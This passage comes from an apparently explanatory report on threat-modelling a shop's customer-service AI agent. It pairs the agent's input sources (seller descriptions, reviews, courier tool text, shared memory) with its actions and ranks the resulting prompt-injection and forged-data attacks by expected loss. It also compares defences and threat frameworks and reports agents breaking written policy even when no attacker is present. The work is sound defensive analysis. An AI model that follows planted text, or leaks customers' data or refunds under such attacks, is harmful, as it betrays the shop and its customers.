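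| What the shop gives up | What the agent can still do | An attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changing things or communicating externally | Answer questions using orders and product pages, while staff pay refunds | A seller's text makes it call a rival's kettle unsafe |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Read reviews and hide abusive ones | A planted review makes it hide praise for a rival |
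| Untrustworthy input | Pay refunds overnight from order records and staff articles | A help-desk employee adds a false rule to an article |

The first option also depends on what counts as external communication. A personal assistant's reply to its user doesn't count, but the shop's customers are outsiders, so replies to them do. If the agent can look up every order, a dishonest customer can ask for someone else's address and get it in the reply. Willison objected to the second option soon after Meta published the rule, arguing that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. The third is hard to achieve because order records contain delivery notes that customers type. An agent that reads its notes from earlier chats would also bring untrustworthy input into a session that seemed to have none.

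Human supervision is not a complete defence either. Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents that asked the user before running a command, but the agents based their explanations on the forged data, so a reasonable person would probably have approved. The approval screen should therefore show the amount and recipient from the shop's own systems, not the agent's account of them.

### Should the shop assume that its model will be hijacked?

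Mellafe Zuvic argues that software should treat the model as compromised from the start. A planted review, a manipulative customer and a backdoor hidden in the model's weights can all lead to a request that a payment system should refuse. Pirch and colleagues make a similar argument by comparison with operating systems, which check what a user may do without judging the user's character. They tested OpenClaw and three related agents and found that several protections failed. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, and enforced file access at the same privilege level as the software that handles incoming text.

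The opposing view is that better models make such precautions too restrictive for what they prevent, and some evidence supports it. In Mellafe Zuvic's own tests, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, while 15 flagship models averaged 18.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. If GPT-5.2 follows planted instructions in only 0.2% of cases, strict separation gives up half of all ordinary tasks to prevent very few successful attacks.

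A defence pays for itself when the loss $D$ from one successful attack satisfies

$$D > \frac{F \times \Delta U}{a \times \Delta p}$$

where $F$ is the cost of failing an honest customer, $\Delta U$ the share of ordinary tasks the defence loses, $a$ the share of conversations that are attacks, and $\Delta p$ the fall in attack success. The table uses Choi and colleagues' results, with an invented cost of $5 per failed customer and one attack in 10,000 conversations.

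| Defence | Attack | $\Delta U$ | $\Delta p$ | Pays if one success costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, strict version | Planted instructions | 50.0 points | At most 0.2 points | $12.5 million |
| CaMeL, strict version | Forged data | 50.0 points | 49.1 points | $51,000 |
| Progent | Forged data | 5.1 points | 26.9 points | $9,500 |

None of these defences would be worthwhile if the worst outcome were the theft of one address, a loss of $40. If it were the theft of every customer's records, with the $200,000 loss assumed earlier, both defences against forged data would be worthwhile, but strict separation against planted instructions alone would not.

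The first row is the best evidence for relying on the model, but it is weak. The 0.2% comes from AgentDojo's standard attacks, and a seller who revised his text would probably succeed more often. The same model's resistance to commands also didn't carry over to forged data. When Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without any tools, each accepted forged values in a common data format 31% to 43% of the time.

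Precautions could also reduce an agent's usefulness less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts this for separation as models get better at writing plans. Simple checks already cause little loss where the rules suit the job, as on τ²-bench. A rule that lets the agent open only the current customer's orders would prevent the $200,000 theft while blocking few honest requests.

Checks also catch ordinary mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that, with no attacker, an unprotected agent running a 26-billion-parameter model broke the airline's written policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something. Their gate cut that rate to 2.6%. On a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation, the unprotected rate was 36.8%. The shop would want a check on who owns an order even if all its customers and sellers were honest, because its agent will sometimes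 refund the wrong order.

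## How would one write the threat model for a particular agent?

The shop can't build every check at once, so it has to work out which attackers could cause the greatest loss. It can list what the agent reads and what it can do, pair each item on the first list with each on the second, and estimate the loss from each pair. The threat model below describes the agent before the shop adds any checks. It covers the shop's money, its customers' data and the advice customers get.

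### What the agent reads and what it can do

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* is a useful template because it states which people and systems it trusts before it describes any attacker. The shop might trust its developers, its order database, its payment software and the company that supplies the model. Everyone else can write in at least one of eight places that the agent reads:

- Chat messages come from customers, who may paste in someone else's text.
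- Delivery notes also come from customers, and reach the agent inside an order record.
- Product descriptions come from outside sellers.
- Reviews come from anyone with an account.
- Refund articles in the knowledge base come from help-desk staff.
- The tracking tool's description and output come from the courier.
- The agent's notes from earlier chats come indirectly from any customer.
- Messages from the manufacturer's agent come from the manufacturer, or from anyone whose text that agent has read.

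The agent acts on the shop's authority, whoever is chatting. The table compares its powers with what a customer could do without it.

| Action | What a customer may do herself | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | See her own | See everyone's |
| Pay refunds | Ask for one within the rules | Pay any amount to any account |
| Send email | Write from her own address | Write to anyone from the shop's address |
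| Save notes | Nothing | Add to a memory it uses with every customer |
| Reply in the chat | Speak for herself | Speak for the shop |
| Message the manufacturer's agent | Make a claim for her own kettle | Make claims in the shop's name |

The shop's existing controls won't reveal when someone misuses these powers, because login checks and file permissions don't show whether an action came from the user's request or from planted text. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* makes the same point about supercomputers.

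### Pairing sources with actions

Eight sources and six actions make 48 pairs. Any source could lead to any action, because the model reads everything in one context window. For each pair, the shop should ask who would gain from it and whether that person has an easier way to get the same thing.

Many pairs can be set aside quickly. For example, a seller could put his own account number in a kettle's product description to divert a refund. But this can work only if a customer asks about the kettle and requests a refund in the same chat. If there are 200 such chats a year, the attack succeeds in 2% of them, and each refund is $50, the shop loses $200 a year.

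For each remaining pair, the shop has to specify the attacker's access, knowledge and goal. The earlier table of profiles gives the access, and the shop assumes that every attacker knows the system prompt and any defences. The shop still has to state each goal so that a program can check whether the attacker achieved it. The seller's goal is to get a customer's address emailed to an account outside the shop, and the dishonest customer's goal is to get a reply that contains another customer's order.

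### Ranking the pairs

The shop can rank the pairs with the earlier formula for expected harm. The exposure is the number of conversations in a year in which an attacker gets a chance. For planted text, it includes only conversations in which the agent reads that text. All the numbers below are invented, for a shop with a million conversations a year.

| Attacker | What the agent does | Exposure | Chance | Loss per success | Expected loss |
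|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, in the chat | Reveals other customers' orders | 20 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Seller, in a description | Emails him customers' addresses | 15,000 | 2% | $40 | $12,000 |
| Customer, in the chat | Pays a refund the rules forbid | 2,000 | 6% | $50 | $6,000 |
| Courier, in the tool description | Copies emails to an outside address | 200 | 50% | $40 | $4,000 |
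| Customer, through shared memory | Applies a false refund rule to later customers | 50 | 10% | $600 | $3,000 |
| Help-desk employee, in a refund article | Pays refunds to his friends | 40 | 90% | $50 | $1,800 |
| Manufacturer's agent, in a message | Pays refunds the manufacturer owes | 200 | 5% | $80 | $800 |
| Reviewer, in a review | Calls a rival's kettle unsafe | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | $500 |
| Total | | | | | $48,100 |

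The expected exposure from a rare event, such as someone tampering with the courier's tool description, is its probability multiplied by the number of conversations it would affect. The shop guesses that there is a 1 in 100 chance of this each year, and that nobody would notice for about a week. The agent would read the altered text in all of that week's 20,000 or so conversations, so the expected exposure is about 200 conversations a year.

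*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also treats risk as a combination of how threatened a system is and how severe the outcome would be. It makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the application. The shop has to decide whether the reviewer's $500 is an acceptable risk.

### Deleting the seller

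If the shop had assumed that everyone with a seller's contract was honest, the total would have been a quarter lower, at $36,100 instead of $48,100. The order of work would also have changed, because one check can deal with several rows. The table is based on the generous assumption that each check removes the whole loss from the rows it addresses.

| Check | Loss it prevents | Loss it appears to prevent without the seller's row |
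|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the current customer's orders | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Email goes only to the address on the order | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| The payment software enforces the refund rules | $11,600 | $11,600 |
| None of these (the reviewer) | $500 | $500 |

If the threat model leaves out the seller, the email check drops from second place to third. If the check costs $6,000 a year to build and run, the shop won't build it, because it would seem to prevent only $4,000 of losses. The shop would then lose $16,000 a year to the seller and the courier. DoomArena's results suggest that leaving out an attacker can also reverse a ranking of models, so the shop might rent the wrong one.

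### How far the ranking depends on guesses

The least certain number is probably the 0.5% chance that a customer gets the agent to reveal everyone's orders. In the next table, only that number changes.

| Chance per attempt | Expected loss from this row | Total | Place of the order check among the three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $32,100 | Third |
| 0.3% | $12,000 | $40,100 | Second |
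| 0.5% | $20,000 | $48,100 | First |
| 3% | $120,000 | $148,100 | First |

A small test couldn't tell these cases apart. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The order check takes priority over the email check once that rate reaches 0.4%, and the shop would need about 750 different attempts, all failing, to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Limiting the agent to the current customer's orders is ordinary access control and may well cost less than the testing, so the shop should build it.

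Errors also multiply, so if each of the three numbers in a row could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Whether a $4,000 row belongs above a $3,000 one isn't worth arguing over. A bad guess is still less dangerous than a missing row, because the shop can correct a guess with better numbers from its logs or tests, but nobody will collect numbers for an attacker who isn't in the table.

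### What to test and what to leave out

The top five rows should each be tested against an attacker who revises the attack after every failure. The employee and the manufacturer's agent need less testing. Once the payment software enforces the refund rules, a tester can send it forged refund requests without running the model and see whether it refuses them.

The writer should give a reason for every omission and a condition for reconsidering it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* excludes, among other things, poisoned training data, theft of the model's weights and attacks on the operating system's core, because it studies how content redirects an agent that already has valid credentials. The shop's list of omissions might look like this.

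| Left out | Reason | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a manager's stolen password | The shop tests its password security separately | The agent gains the power to change staff accounts |
| A hidden flaw in the rented model's weights | The shop can't inspect them, and its checks apply whatever the model requests | The shop downloads a model and runs it itself |
| Floods of messages that stop the chat | The web team already limits traffic | The chat becomes the only way to reach the shop |
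| A reviewer who runs down a rival's kettle | The loss is small, and none of the three checks would prevent it | Bad advice could injure someone |
| The courier and an employee working together | Single attackers come first | A test shows that either of them nearly succeeds alone |

The reason for leaving a threat unaddressed should include who is already dealing with it or the estimated loss. Low likelihood isn't enough by itself. The customer who gets everyone's orders ranks first even though she is the least likely in the ranking to succeed.

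### What the established methods add

The shop could easily have forgotten a row, and five published methods can help it check. STRIDE, a list by Kohnfelder and Garg, covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors.

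*ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and lists specific techniques. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) sets out MAESTRO, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to the marketplace where agents meet users, and lists threats to each. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

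Each of them suggests a threat that the shop's table lacks.

| Method | Latest version | A threat the shop missed |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 1999 | After a dispute, nobody can show who asked for a refund |
| OWASP Top 10 | December 2025 | Staff approve a bad refund because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases | The shop's engineers describe the agent in a blog post, which helps an attacker prepare |
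| MAESTRO | February 2025 | Customers' addresses leak from the logs the shop keeps to investigate attacks |
| NIST taxonomy | March 2025 | The shop trains a model on past chats, so customers write its training data |

All five are weaker at identifying the attacker. The shop would file both a seller's planted description and an email that a customer pasted in under OWASP's category of agent goal hijack, although they come from different people through different channels. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* objects that lists sorted by type of attack don't show a designer where to put a control. MAESTRO's layers help with that, but its wording doesn't always fit planted text. For example, one of its data threats is a compromised retrieval pipeline, but the seller doesn't compromise anything by editing his own page.

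NIST's taxonomy comes closest, since it separates attackers who can send queries from those who can change resources that the model will read. The shop's customer has query access, while the seller and the help-desk employee both have what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, although the employee's articles carry far more authority than a product page. The taxonomy's section on agents is less than a page long.

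Critics say STRIDE works poorly for agents. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, points out that one agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, whereas STRIDE expects each component to have one role. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) argues that STRIDE suits systems with fixed trust boundaries, while an agent's model decides during each run which boundaries to cross. The criticism seems right about STRIDE's procedure but overstated about its categories. The categories describe the seller's attack well enough, as tampering with the agent's input followed by information disclosure. STRIDE doesn't help the shop predict which tool the planted text will reach, but pairing every source with every action makes that prediction unnecessary.

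ATLAS has entries that match the shop's rows, and MITRE D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences, reproduces the closest ones. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which someone places malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it, is closest to the seller's attack, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* is closest to the courier's. D3FEND hasn't yet linked either technique to the parts of a system that a defender would protect. Some of ATLAS's tactics reflect its origins in attacks on machine learning systems. For example, it describes exfiltration as theft of AI artifacts or of information about the AI system, while the shop worries about theft of customers' addresses.

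None of these methods gives the shop figures for likelihood and impact. Huang's procedure includes a step for assessing both, but the shop has to make the estimates. ATLAS can help a little because it labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that uses these labels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. A label can support a guess that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone will try it on a shop.

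Lists of threats can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call OWASP's ten risks the "lived experience" of early adopters, but they give named examples for only six. One of those examples, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers.

The methods are most useful when combined with the shop's own pairs. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and drew the sequence of steps in each to find the techniques that attackers depend on. In the shop's table, the email tool is one such dependency, because both the seller and the courier need it.

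### When to revise it

The threat model goes out of date whenever a source or action is added or removed. A new data source adds six source-action pairs, one for each action, and a new action adds eight. A tool that both returns text from a new outside source and allows a new action raises the total from 48 to 63.

Some changes add no new pair but raise the numbers in the table. If the shop lets the agent read a sister company's orders, a successful theft of records costs more. If the shop had kept a separate memory for each customer, a false refund rule would affect only the chats of the person who planted it, and merging the memories would raise the loss to the $3,000 in the table. Switching to a new model changes every chance of success in the table.

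Leath and Huang call this drift, and recommend checking for it with every code change. Their program, TITO, scans a proposed change and reports only the threats it introduces, so developers don't have to read the same findings each time. Checking every change is sensible even without TITO, since the person who adds a tool can write its new pairs in the same document.

But a scan of the shop's code would miss changes made elsewhere. The shop might let anyone sell in its catalogue without checking their identity, which could multiply the seller's exposure without any change to the code. The courier could rewrite its tool description on its own server. The shop should therefore also review the table when it changes who has write access, after any incident, and on a fixed date. ATLAS's monthly releases are a convenient reminder for the scheduled review. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling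 Guide v1.0* (2025) will matter more if the shop's agent starts to work with several other agents instead of one.

### What a test report should state

A reader of a test report needs to know which row of the threat model the test covers. For the seller, the shop's report might say (with invented results):

- The attacker could edit one product description. He knew the system prompt and the email check, but not the customers' questions.
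- He made 600 different attempts and revised the text after each failure.
- An attempt succeeded if an email containing a customer's address reached an account outside the shop. Two did, or 0.33%.
- Without an attack, the agent completed 170 of 200 ordinary tasks.
- The test used the model, prompt, tools and memory that were in service on 1 December.
- Nobody tested the courier, the employee or a seller who also writes in the chat.

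The last point is the easiest to leave out, but it is the one a manager most needs, because without it a reader could mistake 0.33% for the agent's overall failure rate.

Baek and colleagues found that published studies were hard to compare because they used different metrics and didn't fully record the agent's state. The state can matter a great deal, since the memory attack that Sunil and colleagues tested mostly failed once the memory held a few genuine records. The shop should therefore save a copy of the memory with the test, along with the attack texts and the scoring program. Baek and colleagues caution that published code lets others inspect a method but doesn't prove that they could reproduce the result.

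### Do such exercises find more flaws?

The direct evidence is weak. Leath and Huang ran TITO on what they call a representative agent with five tools, and within seconds it listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. They say the MAESTRO layers showed how separate weaknesses combined into one attack, from a user's message through the model to the command line and the database. But they developed the tool, and they don't give results for the same code without MAESTRO or for an engineer working by hand. Much of the benefit they describe is that familiar findings were given higher priority.

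The most serious finding was that the program sent its OpenAI password to an outside address. If that address was OpenAI's own, this is how customers normally identify themselves. Leath and Huang also report that teams using the tool changed how they write code, but give no measurements.

The Cline attack provides indirect support, because pairing the titles of problem reports with the agent's power to run commands would have exposed the weakness, although the right pair is much easier to see after an attack. A convincing experiment would give several teams the same agent with known flaws, have only some of them write a threat model, and compare how many flaws each team found in the same time.

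The shop can at least estimate how many serious pairs it has overlooked by having two people list the pairs separately. If one finds ten serious pairs, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, then the second person found 40% of the first person's pairs. If the second person also found 40% of all serious pairs, the total is about $8 / 0.4 = 20$. Together they have found 14, so about six are missing. The true number is probably higher, because two people from the same shop are likely to overlook the same attackers, especially their own colleagues.
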